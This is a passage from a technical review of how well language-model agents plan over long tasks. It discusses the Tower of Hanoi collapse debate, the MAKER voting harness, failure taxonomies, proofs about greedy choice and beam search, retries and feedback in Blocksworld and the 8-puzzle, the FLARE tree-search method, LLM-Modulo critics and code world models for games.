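Self-conditioning or a crowded context would make the fall even steeper. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the collapse whether the models reached a limit on reasoning or simply made too many mistakes.

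Sinha and colleagues argue that the models fail because they make mistakes in carrying out the plan. They point out that the models follow the correct solution for many moves before they go wrong, which suggests that they know the plan. The Apple researchers' own experiments offer some support for this. When they put the solution method in the prompt, the models collapsed at about the same point. If the models had been failing because they couldn't find a plan, giving them one should have helped. The Apple researchers saw this result as further evidence of a limit on reasoning, because a model that reasons well ought to be able to follow a procedure. The two sides disagree partly about whether "reasoning" includes carrying out a long procedure without errors, which it doesn't need to for the question of myopic planning.

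Other replies blamed the test. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists A. Lawsen and the model Claude Opus as authors, argued that the full list of moves was too long for the models' output limits, and that models did well when they could write a program that prints the moves. It also noted that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles have no solution. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan similarly described the collapse as an "agentic gap" that results from making models do everything in text, without tools. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested models on the Tower of Hanoi in smaller stages, which eased the output problem, and found that they still struggled at around eight disks.

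Writing a program is an impressive way to solve the puzzle, but then ordinary code, rather than the model, carries out the steps. The program shows that the model knows the method, but not how reliably the model could apply it a thousand times.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues built a harness called MAKER to test whether a model could apply the method that often. They ran it on the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning. MAKER completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

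The model did not have to work out a strategy. Every prompt contained this one:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If the previous move did move the smallest disk, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

This procedure solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. Each move follows from the previous move and the current position, so a planning horizon of one step is enough for all million moves. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution and not insight. They also report that models usually suggest this strategy when the prompt doesn't provide one, so the models in Apple's experiments probably knew a workable method too.

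The harness asked the model for one move per call. Each prompt contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned a move and the resulting position, which the harness passed on to the next call. This addresses most of the failures in the first table, because the context can't overflow, every prompt includes the goal, and no prompt contains a long record of earlier mistakes.

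For each move, the harness collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers are all the same (the worst case), an answer that wins by a lead of k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for answers of normal length. Without voting, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because each vote is for a whole answer, and an answer with more moves is less likely to be entirely right.

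These figures assume independent errors, but the errors in the run were not entirely independent. With independent errors, at most one or two moves in the whole run should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The researchers found many more when they counted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. The harness therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which removed some of the shared errors. One move still took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers that the researchers printed for this move, the model had read one list backwards. Disk 14 was at the bottom of the peg and disk 2 was on top, but the model took disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, but the run would have failed if this misreading had been slightly more common.

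Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting barely helped Gemma3-12B with its running totals. Voting probably helped more in MAKER because the model could reason in writing before each answer, its context did not include earlier mistakes, and the right answer was nearly always far more common than any wrong one. Voting makes a reliable model more reliable, but it does little when a model's errors are correlated across samples.

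MAKER is strong evidence that the collapse Apple reported was not a limit on what a model can do inside a harness. The model's error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. But the result doesn't show whether the model could have found a strategy for an unfamiliar puzzle, or recognized that an attractive move leads to a dead end. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues let the model propose ways to split up the problem and vote on them. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a step towards planning, although the ways to split up a multiplication are well known.

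### Sorting failures by cause

Most real tasks don't come with a correct strategy, so diagnosing a failed run means reading its record and judging what went wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* does this with a benchmark called HORIZON, which takes tasks that agents could usually do and lengthens them by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. Agents failed 1,995 of the 3,132 runs. A language model then read the failed runs and sorted them into seven categories: planning error, environment (such as an unnoticed page change), misunderstood instruction, false assumption, forgotten constraint, memory limit and accumulated earlier errors.

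| Domain | Failed runs | Share put down to planning error |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% |
| Operating systems | 1,282 | 36.7% |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% |

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory problems become dominant as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone are unlikely to solve them. Their "planning error" category is much broader than myopic planning, so this does not necessarily contradict the idea that long tasks mostly fail in execution. The category includes cases where an agent has a suitable plan but gives the wrong command or makes a syntax error, which this report would call execution errors. It also includes agents that leave out part of a request. For example, one agent was asked for several statistics about the high schools in a county and returned only one. The published figures do not separate out choices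 that looked good at first but had bad consequences later.

The set-up of the robot-arm tasks also makes the 94.9% share unsurprising. The agent had to write out the whole sequence of movements in advance, and a simulator then carried it out, so almost any mistake the agent made would be a mistake in the plan.

Compounding explains only part of the decline in the robot-arm tasks. The GPT agent's success rate was 93% on the shortest tasks, then fell to 41%, 26% and 7% as they got longer. If each level had simply added one more independent task of the same difficulty, the rate would have fallen only to 86%, 79% and 74%. Combining the tasks made them harder, and planning is a plausible reason.

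The reliability of the labels is uncertain. Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, 2% of the failures, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They evidently disagreed about many cases. The model's agreement with one of the experts was higher, at 0.84, which shows that it can reproduce one person's judgement on a small sample but not that the judgement is correct.

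The totals are also inconsistent. The shares by domain imply that 51% of all failures were planning errors, while the shares by model imply 57%. The main text lists the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but a figure caption lists GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper describes a shift towards planning and memory problems, but its published breakdowns are by domain and model, not by task length, so they don't directly show that shift.

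Researchers who classify failures in different runs can get very different results. HORIZON attributes almost no failures to accumulated earlier errors (0.1% in operating systems and none elsewhere). Sinha and colleagues manually reviewed annotated failures from three other agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. The tasks and definitions both differed, and Sinha and colleagues admit that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is subjective. Labels like these are useful for finding things to fix, but they are weak evidence about how far ahead a model plans.

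### Better scores without better planning

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. It completes the task in 13% of runs. A new harness checks each step and repeats the ones that fail, which raises the step accuracy to 99.5%. The agent now completes 61% of runs, although it still chooses its steps by the same rule. The same arithmetic applies to measures of the longest task a model can complete, such as METR's time horizons, which a later section discusses.

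Even a change in the agent's choices might not mean that it plans further ahead. Suppose that in the A/B example, B's reward of 10 arrives only after another 100 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent reaches that reward 37% of the time, so B is worth 1 + 3.7 = 4.7 on average, less than A's 5. At 99.9% accuracy, it reaches the reward 90% of the time, and B is worth about 10. An agent that plans well and knows how often it makes mistakes should therefore choose A with the unreliable harness and B with the reliable one. To an observer, the better harness would seem to have made the agent plan further ahead, even though its planning horizon was already long enough.

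An improvement from a harness on a long task therefore does not by itself show that the harness helps with planning. Testing for that requires a task with a myopic trap, where an agent that picks A fails even if it carries out every later step perfectly. The test must also compare harnesses under which the agent executes steps equally reliably. The running totals task and the Tower of Hanoi with a strategy in the prompt have no such trap.

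## Why retries, feedback and self-review may not lengthen the horizon

A harness can easily rerun a model, give it feedback on its errors or prompt it to criticize its own work. These techniques can help with a myopic trap only if they change the agent's early choice.

### The argument and its two proofs

The case that Wang and colleagues make against such techniques, extended to plain retries, rests on four claims:

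- A model that reasons step by step takes the action with the best score at the present step.
- That score need not reflect later consequences, so it can rank a trap above the right action.
- Retries, self-reflection and wider search still choose by scores of this kind.
- An agent that has entered a trap rarely gets out again.

As a formula, the greedy choice in state s is

π(s) = argmax r̂(s, a, T(s, a))

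where T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, r̂ is the score for that one step, and argmax picks the action with the highest score. The formula takes the next state into account but nothing after it. For their proofs, Wang and colleagues use a more general score, û(s, a), and assume very little about it. In particular, û need not estimate the return that an action eventually leads to.

Their Proposition 3.1 applies to any state in which û ranks action a above action b. For any horizon of at least two steps and any positive number M, there is a deterministic environment in which the greedy policy gets a return of 0 and the best policy gets at least M. The proof constructs such an environment, which can be pictured as two doors. The model scores the left door 0.6 and the right door 0.4. Going through either door gives no reward, and only one further move is possible behind each. That move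 gives a reward of 0 on the left and M on the right. The greedy policy goes left and ends with 0. Since M can be as large as we like, there is no limit to how far the greedy policy can fall short of the best one.

The proof is valid, but it applies less to language models than it seems to, because it fixes the scores and then builds an environment in which they are wrong. A model that reads a description of the rooms may well change its scores when the description changes. The proposition shows that no fixed ranking is safe in every environment, which is also true of a person's first impressions. It doesn't show how often a real model's scores favour a trap, nor does it apply where the scores already reflect later rewards.

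Keeping several options open does not always avoid the trap. Beam search extends many partial plans at once and keeps only the B plans with the highest total score so far. For any width B, some environment and set of scores will make beam search discard the best plan at the first step (Proposition 3.2). Suppose B is 3 and the agent can choose among four decoys, each with a score of 1, and one good action with a score of 0. The beam keeps three decoys and drops the good action, which was the only way to reach M. A beam of width 8 would fail in the same way with nine decoys.

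This too is a worst case. If a task has five possible first actions, a beam of width 5 keeps them all. But that isn't enough here, because the decoys still have the highest total score when the search ends. The harness would also need a verifier that compares the actual rewards. Wang and colleagues also prove that one step of true lookahead avoids the two-door trap, and the next section covers that kind of search.

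### Traps in a knowledge graph

To see whether real scores favour traps, Wang and colleagues had models answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network in which the points are people, places and things and the links are facts about them. Take the question "In which city did this film's director grow up?" The right path goes from the film to its director and then to a city. A link called "filming location" leads to a city straight away, but it may be the wrong city, with no route back to the director. (The example is invented.)

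The questions came from two standard collections: WebQSP, where most questions need one or two links, and ComplexWebQuestions, where they typically need two to four. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B by default and changed only how the agent chose its links.

A first action counted as a trap if it had one of the highest local scores but led to a much worse position than some alternative did, for instance a position from which the answer could not be reached. Each question also had to have a first action that led to the answer and was not a trap.

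| How the agent chose | Took a trap first, ComplexWebQuestions | Took a trap first, WebQSP | Recovered after first error, ComplexWebQuestions | Recovered after first error, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single step | 56.3% | 51.8% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 72.4% | 69.9% | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| Two-step lookahead | 24.7% | 18.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |

Beam search took traps more often than single-step choice did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adding up local scores over several steps, which amplifies their errors. Yet beam search also gave more correct answers. In one of the two agent frameworks they tested, it raised LLaMA 8B's accuracy from 46.9% to 51.3% on ComplexWebQuestions and from 73.8% to 77.1% on WebQSP. Keeping more options open therefore helped somewhat, even though it made the first choice worse.

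The trap rates and the accuracy figures can't come from the same set of questions. If a single-step agent took a trap on 51.8% of WebQSP questions and recovered from 6.1% of its errors, it could answer at most about 51% correctly, but its reported accuracy is 73.8%. The trap rates probably come from a harder subset, so traps are likely less common in the full collection.

Part of the result follows from the definition of a trap. A trap must have a high local score, so an agent that follows local scores is bound to take many of them. It is more informative that such traps exist in ordinary questions and that looking two steps ahead avoids more than half of them. The harness also imposed the single-step rule, so the experiment shows what happens when software requests a score at each link and follows the highest one. A model that could write out several complete paths before choosing might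 do better.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues forced the agent's first action. All the strategies performed equally well after a correct first action, and all failed after a trap. They conclude that early commitment is the main cause of failure on longer questions. They give no figures for this test, and the failures after a trap are partly true by definition, since some traps put the answer out of reach. The result for correct first actions is stronger evidence because it traces the difference between the strategies to the first step. However, the first step is a large part of the task on questions that need only two or three links.

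### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose an agent avoids a trap with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts avoids it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 2%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 18% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 87% of the time. With five independent traps, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion.

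| Attempts | One trap | Two traps | Five traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.4% | 0.000003% |
| 100 | 87% | 4% | 0.00003% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 33% | 0.0003% |

So retries can solve a task with one trap, but they quickly become impractical as the number of traps grows. Having a 50% chance of solving a task with five traps would take more than 200 million attempts.

Even the favourable figures depend on three things that a harness may not have.

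Retries help only if the harness can return to a point before the trap. It can restore files or restart a game, but it can't undo the deletion of the only backup in the last section's example.

**Independent attempts.** The average value of p can overstate how much retries help. If p is 4% on half the tasks and zero on the other half, it still averages 2%, but a hundred attempts solve only 49% of the tasks, compared with 87% if p were 2% on every task. Leaving a failed attempt in the context may also make the next one more like it.

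Retries need a **verifier** to recognize the successful attempt. Suppose the verifier accepts every success but also 1% of failures. With one trap and p at 2%, about a third of the attempts it accepts are failures. With five traps, practically all the attempts it accepts are failures.

A harness could greatly improve the agent's chances by saving its progress after each trap. Each trap would then take 50 attempts on average, and all five would take about 250. But to save at the right moment, the harness has to detect that the agent has just avoided a trap, which may not be evident until many steps later.

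### Step-by-step feedback in Blocksworld

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared blind retries with feedback after every action. It used Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The rules are written in PDDL, a formal language for stating when each action is possible and what it changes. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had three minutes for each of 102 problems.

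In the blind condition, the model wrote a complete plan and a reliable program checked it. If the plan was wrong, the harness discarded it and asked the model to start again, without explaining the error. In the feedback condition, the model took one action at a time. After each action, a simulator reported the blocks' new positions and whether the model had reached the goal. The model could start over whenever it judged that the attempt was going badly.

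| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retries | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Step-by-step feedback and resets | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Classical planning program | 87 (85.3%) | none |

Feedback solved three more problems than blind retries, at 5.7 times the cost per solution. Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so a difference of three could easily be chance. On problems 81 to 90, which are among the harder ones, blind retries solved five and feedback solved two.

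The blind condition also shows how much p can vary from problem to problem. The model made a median of two attempts on the problems it solved and 15 on those it failed. If every attempt on every problem had a 30% chance of success, the median for solved problems would still be about two, but only one problem in 200 would remain unsolved after 15 attempts. The model failed on 37 of 102. Repeated attempts evidently helped with problems it could already solve fairly often and did little for the rest. The researchers had also set the randomness of the model's output quite low, which probably made its attempts more alike.

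Göbel and colleagues suggest that the kind of feedback explains the small gain. A coding agent sees compiler errors and failed tests, which come from outside the model and point to a fault. The simulator reports only the state of the blocks, so the model has to judge for itself whether it is getting closer to the goal. It gave up on six problems as unsolvable, but blind retries solved four of them. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by giving the model richer feedback.

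Two features of the test limit what the result shows. First, Blocksworld has no irreversible traps. An agent can always put a block back, so a bad action wastes time but doesn't ruin the task. Second, the time limit was harder on the agent that acted step by step, because a plan of 180 actions left it about one second per action.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents more generally. It describes tasks to agents in ordinary language and checks their behaviour against hidden PDDL models. It finds little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures make the agents competent planners.

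### Legal moves in the 8-puzzle

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested feedback on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid with one empty space until they are in order. The hardest starting positions need 31 moves. Four models tried the same 50 puzzles without running any code.

The models first had one attempt to write a complete list of moves. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a simple search and 22% with examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Written search seems to have helped this model somewhat, which counts against treating all written reasoning as greedy choice. But GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with either kind of example than with none.

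The researchers then gave each model up to three further attempts at the puzzles it had failed. Each attempt started from the last valid position in the previous attempt. In one condition, the model received no feedback. In another, they told it what had gone wrong, such as an illegal move. In the condition with the most feedback, they also told it how many moves the shortest solution would take.

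GPT-5-Thinking rose from 30% to 68% with the most generous feedback. It took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. The hint about the shortest solution is unusual feedback, because a search program had to work it out. It gives the distance to the goal, but not which move would reduce it. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached their best score, 18%, without any feedback, though Gemini matched it in one of the feedback conditions. For these two models, most of the benefit probably came from the extra attempts and the saved progress.

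In the final experiment, the harness listed the legal moves, the model picked one, and the harness updated the board. This repeated for up to 50 moves. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the limit, and got about six steps closer to the goal in about 47 moves. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal.

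The harness is another possible explanation. Under its prompt, the model had to choose the single move that makes the most progress toward the goal and answer with one number and no explanation. The next call included the new board and the previous move, but no plan and no record of earlier positions. In the 8-puzzle, a player often has to move a tile out of place temporarily to get another one past it, so the move that makes the most visible progress can be the wrong one. Loops were also hard to notice, because the model could see only the last move, and the shortest way back to an earlier position, apart from directly undoing a move, takes 12 moves.

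GPT-5-Thinking solved 15 of the 50 puzzles when it could write a whole solution, but none when it had to choose one move at a time. A lack of planning ability alone is hard to reconcile with that drop. The harness seems to have turned a mediocre planner into something close to Wang and colleagues' greedy policy. The experiment supports their claim about that policy and also shows that a harness can shorten a model's horizon. A fairer test would show the model every position it had visited and let it keep its plan.

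### Feedback that reaches the early choice

The reports in Blocksworld and the list of legal moves in the 8-puzzle describe the current position. Other kinds of feedback can include the results of an earlier choice, which is evidence against the claim that a retry always uses the same scores.

In the A/B example, suppose the first attempt takes A and ends with 5. The harness adds a note: "A ended with 5. Try the other option." The second attempt takes B and ends with 11, and the harness keeps the better result. This requires no advance knowledge that 11 was possible. The note serves the same purpose as value backup. Proposition 3.1 doesn't cover this case, because the note changes the model's scores after the environment has been fixed.

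The number of attempts an agent needs can depend heavily on what it learns from each failure. In a task with five choices in a row, each between a trap and a good action, an agent whose harness can restart the task needs at most six attempts if its notes correctly identify the trap after each failure. If the notes record only which combinations failed, it may need 32. An agent that learns nothing from its failures and avoids each trap 2% of the time would need hundreds of millions.

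It can be hard to tell which choice caused a failure. When a test fails at the end of a long programming task, the cause might be the last edit or a design decision made a hundred steps earlier. If the model writes its own note on what went wrong, it may blame the last edit because that is where the error appeared. Even a correct note helps only if the agent follows it and the next task is similar enough for it to apply. On a new task with different pitfalls, the agent plans no further ahead than it did before.

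The measured gains from self-review are modest. Wang and colleagues tested it in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and use objects through text commands. ReAct, a standard agent that alternates reasoning and action, succeeded in 61.3% of tasks. Reflexion, which has the model critique its failures and try again, succeeded in 64.2%. The difference is about six of the 200 tasks, which could be chance. Göbel and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Stechly and colleagues in which the gains from repeated self-critique came from sampling more answers and checking them with an external verifier, and the critique itself added nothing.

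The same ALFWorld comparison contains a better argument against the first of the four claims, that step-by-step reasoning is greedy. An agent trained through reinforcement learning to think before it acts succeeded in 77.4% of tasks, and Wang and colleagues credit it with partial lookahead. If they are right, a chain of thought can do some planning, depending on how the model was trained. But the four-in-a-row experiments described earlier show that a model that writes lookahead down may not use it.

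### Research agents that reviewed their own work

Puzzles are a poor guide to how an agent performs when it has days to work and can start over at any time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and further money for experiments. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

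The researchers had told the agents to get regular reviews of their drafts from a second AI agent and from outside reviewing software. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later pointed out. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their findings. Both had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both finished early, with more than half of the money for model calls unspent.

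These agents had the time, money and freedom to abandon an approach and start again, and their reviewers were right about many of the weaknesses. But the harness left the decision to start again to the model, which kept repairing the current draft. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a defect in OpenClaw is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

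But Codex also left that decision with the model. A harness could instead count the rejections and, after the third, clear the context and start a new attempt with a note saying which approach had failed. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such a harness, although they plan to improve their scaffolds in later experiments. Their results are evidence against offering a model reviews and hoping it will reconsider its early choices, but they provide little evidence about a harness that forces it to reconsider.

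It is also unclear whether short-sightedness was the cause. An agent might stick with a weak approach because it expects a new one to be no better. The study can't settle this, because it had only two papers and its graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay about the study, Kapoor and Narayanan report that their co-authors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they became locked into their early beliefs and couldn't make good use of criticism. A forced restart with a cleared context might help with locked-in beliefs, but it would do little for an agent that has no better idea to try.

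## Harnesses that search ahead

An agent that retries learns that an action leads to a trap only after taking it. A harness that searches ahead simulates the alternatives and compares where they lead before the agent acts. This adds the lookahead and value backup that greedy choice lacks. The hard part is making the simulation accurate enough. Some systems use the exact rules of the task, some have the model predict what will happen, and some have the model write a simulator as a program.

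### How FLARE chooses an action

Wang and colleagues designed FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation) to avoid the early traps they had found in step-by-step agents. It uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method originally developed for playing games. MCTS simulates a limited number of runs rather than every sequence of actions, and directs most of them towards actions that have done well so far.

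Each run starts from the agent's current state. In every state s that the search already knows, the run takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c·√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

Q(s, a) is the average score of earlier runs that took action a in state s. N(s) is the number of runs that passed through the state, N(s, a) is the number of those that took action a, and c is a constant set to 1.4. The first term favours actions that have led to good outcomes, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose ten runs have passed through a state. Seven took A and averaged 0.5, and three took B and averaged 0.4. The formula gives A about 1.25 and B about 1.46, so the next run takes B despite its lower average.

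To choose one real action, the harness does the following:

1. It follows the formula through the part of the tree that it has already built.
2. When it reaches a new state, it asks the language model to propose up to eight actions, and ignores all others.
3. It uses the true rules of the environment to work out where each simulated action leads, for up to three actions per run.
4. It has a language model score the whole run by comparing it with other simulated runs. To save effort, it stores up to 200 scored runs and reuses an old score if a new run is similar enough.
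5. It adds the score to the average Q of every action in the run, including the first. This is the value backup.
6. After 16 runs, it carries out the first action with the highest Q, and then starts a new search from the resulting state.

Because the scores are unreliable, the harness carries out only one action before searching again. If it carried out a whole simulated plan, an early misjudgement would affect everything after it, whereas a new search can revise the plan. Sixteen runs spread over eight possible first actions is only two runs each, so the result depends heavily on the model's proposals and judgements.

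### What lookahead guarantees

Proposition 3.3 in the same paper compares lookahead with choosing by step-by-step scores. It states that in some deterministic environments, any policy that relies only on such scores gets a return of zero, while a policy that looks one step ahead under the true rules gets the best possible return. The proof goes back to the two doors from the last section. The agent simulates both and adds up the rewards:

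- Left door: 0 + 0 = 0
- Right door: 0 + M = M

Lookahead chooses the right-hand door even if the model's initial scores favoured the left. "Any policy" is a little too strong, since a policy whose scores happened to favour the right-hand door would also get the reward M. The proof shows that lookahead finds the reward however misleading the scores are.

"One step" here means one step beyond the action under consideration. Wang and colleagues count differently in their appendix, where lookahead of depth 1 includes only the immediate reward. That reward is zero for both doors, so the agent would fall back on its first impression and go left. By that count, the agent needs a depth of 2 to choose correctly.

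The appendix also deals with rewards that arrive too late for the search to see. Suppose a task has H steps, the agent looks k steps ahead (by the appendix's count), and the largest reward for a single step is R_max. Proposition B.1 says that in the worst case the agent falls short of the best return by at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the environment that proves this, the agent faces one choice after another, and the reward for each right choice comes just after the simulation ends. The options look equal, and the agent's first impression is wrong every time. In a 100-step task with three-step lookahead, it misses 24 rewards. With nine-step lookahead, it still misses nine.

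The proposition assumes that everything beyond the simulation is worth zero. An agent with a good estimate of that later value would not have this problem. FLARE's judge might provide such an estimate when it scores an unfinished run.

### FLARE's results and costs

In the main tests, an agent again answers questions by following links in a knowledge graph. GrailQA is an additional, more complex set of questions. The figures are averages over four models and two agent frameworks.

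| How the agent chose | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

LLaMA-8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of the six combinations of question set and framework, and the two nearly tied in the sixth (58.1% and 58.2%). FLARE's margin over specialized systems is smaller. Its best score on ComplexWebQuestions is 79.1%, compared with 75.0% for the published version of Plan-on-Graph, one of the two frameworks, and at most 69.7% for the single-step version of that framework.

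It isn't clear which part of FLARE produces its advantage over two-step lookahead. Two-step lookahead already avoided most of the traps that catch a single-step agent. It took a trap first on 23.6% of questions on average, compared with 17.8% for FLARE. Yet FLARE raised accuracy over lookahead by about as much as lookahead had raised it over single-step choice. Better recovery from mistakes may be part of the reason. The judge may be another part, because two-step lookahead adds up local scores, whereas in FLARE a language model compares whole runs. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same judge, but the ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) cover only the two features that save computation. They used LLaMA-8B:

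| Version of FLARE | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.9% | 21,000 |
| No limit on proposed actions | 69.5% | 15,000 |
| No limit, with a larger budget | 75.4% | 61,000 |
| No reuse of scores | 74.6% | 34,000 |
| No reuse of scores, with about the original budget | 72.7% | 22,000 |

Without a limit on the number of options, the search needed almost three times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, because it explored branches that the model would have ruled out.

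The only test outside knowledge graphs was in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where some plausible actions lead to irreversible dead ends. FLARE succeeded in 77.8% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for ReAct, a difference of 33 tasks out of 200. An MCTS agent that committed to its whole plan succeeded in 73.5%. FLARE's lead over that agent suggests that replanning after each action helps, but it is only about nine tasks and could be chance.

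Wang and colleagues also reviewed 50 failed runs for each method and question set. Most failures with single-step choice and beam search came from a bad early choice, while FLARE's came mostly from looping or stopping too soon. This suggests that FLARE's search largely fixed the problem of bad early choices, at least where the harness had an exact map of the environment.

### Proposals and critics

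In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) give the model a smaller role. They argue that a language model can't plan reliably by itself but can suggest plans for other programs to check. Sharon (2026) gives the usual reason for this unreliability in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*. When a model writes a plan one token at a time, nothing guarantees that each action will be possible when its turn comes or that the plan will reach the goal.

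In an LLM-Modulo system, the model writes a complete plan and a set of critics checks it. If any critic finds a fault, the harness returns the criticism to the model and asks for a new plan. The loop ends when all the critics accept the plan or the harness reaches its limit on rounds. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies this to travel planning with a limit of ten rounds. One critic might add up the cost of the trip, and another might check that the traveller has somewhere to sleep every night.

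If the critics are sound, meaning that they never accept a faulty plan, every plan the system accepts is correct, however bad the model is. But the system may not find a plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that finding one depends on whether the model can generate all the candidates that might be needed. A sound critic can also still allow a myopic choice. In the A/B example, A followed by its only remaining move is a valid plan, so a critic that checks only validity accepts it. To get B, the harness needs a critic that requires a return above 5 or compares several plans.

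Unlike FLARE, the loop has no search tree and no value backup. The critics see the whole plan, so they can take late consequences into account, and a plan that leads into a trap does no damage because it hasn't been carried out yet. But the model has to work out from the criticism which early choice to change. Sharon calls this type of method iterative repair, as opposed to building a solution step by step.

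Some later results suggest that the "can't" in the title is too strong. In the 8-puzzle experiments, GPT-5-Thinking, a reasoning model, solved 30% of the puzzles without a critic. Feedback and further attempts more than doubled that figure, which is roughly the improvement Kambhampati and colleagues would expect. Göbel and colleagues' blind retries in Blocksworld are a minimal version of the loop, with a reliable checker but no explanation of why a plan failed. The model solved most of the problems that way, but fewer than a classical planning program did. Both results fit the weaker claim that a model's plan isn't guaranteed to be correct. A better model should need fewer rounds, but anyone who has to be sure a plan is correct still needs the critic.

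### Search in board games

FLARE depends on exact rules and LLM-Modulo on exact critics. A language model can do much of this work itself if its training has prepared it to, as research on chess, Connect Four and Hex has shown. The training taught a model to predict the board after a move and to estimate who was winning. There are then two ways to add search:

- In external search, an ordinary program runs MCTS and calls the model to guide the simulated games and evaluate positions. It doesn't consult a game engine.
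- In internal search, the model writes out the search tree as text, followed by its final choice. Its training has taught it to produce both.

Both approaches made the model play much better than it did without search. In chess, the model reached grandmaster level with a search budget closer to a human's than to a chess engine's.

In external search, a program reliably tracks and compares every branch. Internal search needs no such program, but the model must learn to use the tree it writes. The four-in-a-row experiments suggest that general-purpose models don't usually do this. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, accept that specialist models can play strongly but say that general-purpose models often lack deep tactical foresight. Their method lets a general-purpose model contribute to a search without special training.

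### When the model writes the simulator

In this method, the model writes a program, called a code world model, that simulates the game. Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in ordinary language and the records of five games. The model wrote Python code that lists the legal moves, computes the next position and detects when the game is over. The harness tested the code against the records and sent any errors back to the model until the code passed every test or the budget ran out. MCTS then ran 1,000 simulations with this code before each move.

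The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. Each pairing played 200 games:

| Game | Wins for the search system | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Generalized chess | 200 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (the rest were draws) | 0 |

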